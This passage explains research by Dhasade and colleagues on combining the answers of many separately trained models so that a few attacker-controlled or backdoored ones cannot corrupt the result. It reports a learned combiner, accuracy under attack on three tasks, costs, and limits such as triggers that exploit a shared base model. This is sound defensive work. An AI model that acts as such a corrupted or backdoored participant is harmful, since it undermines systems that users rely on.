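Dhasade and colleagues therefore also trained a small neural network to combine the answers. It converts each model's probabilities into features, takes their trimmed mean and uses a second stage to choose the class from the result. During training, they repeatedly replaced the answers of a few randomly chosen models with the most damaging ones they could find. The training also needs trusted data, so they set aside 10% of the original training data for it.

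The table shows accuracy under the most damaging of six attacks, when attackers controlled four of the 17 models, which were trained on uneven data. In four of the six attacks, the attackers knew exactly how the server combined the models' answers.

| Combining rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 24.6% | 39.3% | 54.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 27.8% | 41.7% | 53.2% |
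| Trimmed mean | 27.2% | 44.9% | 55.3% |
| Learned combiner | 48.2% | 49.6% | 77.5% |

The learned combiner did best on all three tasks, by 4.7 to 22.2 points. Its accuracy did not fall further when attackers had more computation than the training had allowed for. Without attackers, it was slightly less accurate than alternatives trained only on honest answers. The theorem covers the trimmed mean but not the learned combiner, so a cleverer attack might still defeat the combiner, and an accuracy of 48% on ten classes is also far from safe.

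The computation and memory required grow with the number of models. Answering one question takes 17 model runs instead of one, and all 17 sets of parameters have to stay in memory somewhere. In the setting that Dhasade and colleagues study, the owners keep and run their own models, which divides the work among them but sends every question to every owner. For ten language models of 8 billion parameters each, a single server would need to hold 80 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for a merged model.

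Combining answers also works best when all the models can do the same task, because the honest majority can then outvote a model with a backdoor. In a group of specialists, only one model might be able to read traffic signs, and outvoting it would remove that skill. A shared base model also weakens the protection, because a trigger that exploits the base model's weaknesses may fool several honest models at once. The experiments used classifiers with at most 100 possible answers, whereas a language model can answer in countless ways. Two good answers may have few words in common, so a server can't simply average them.
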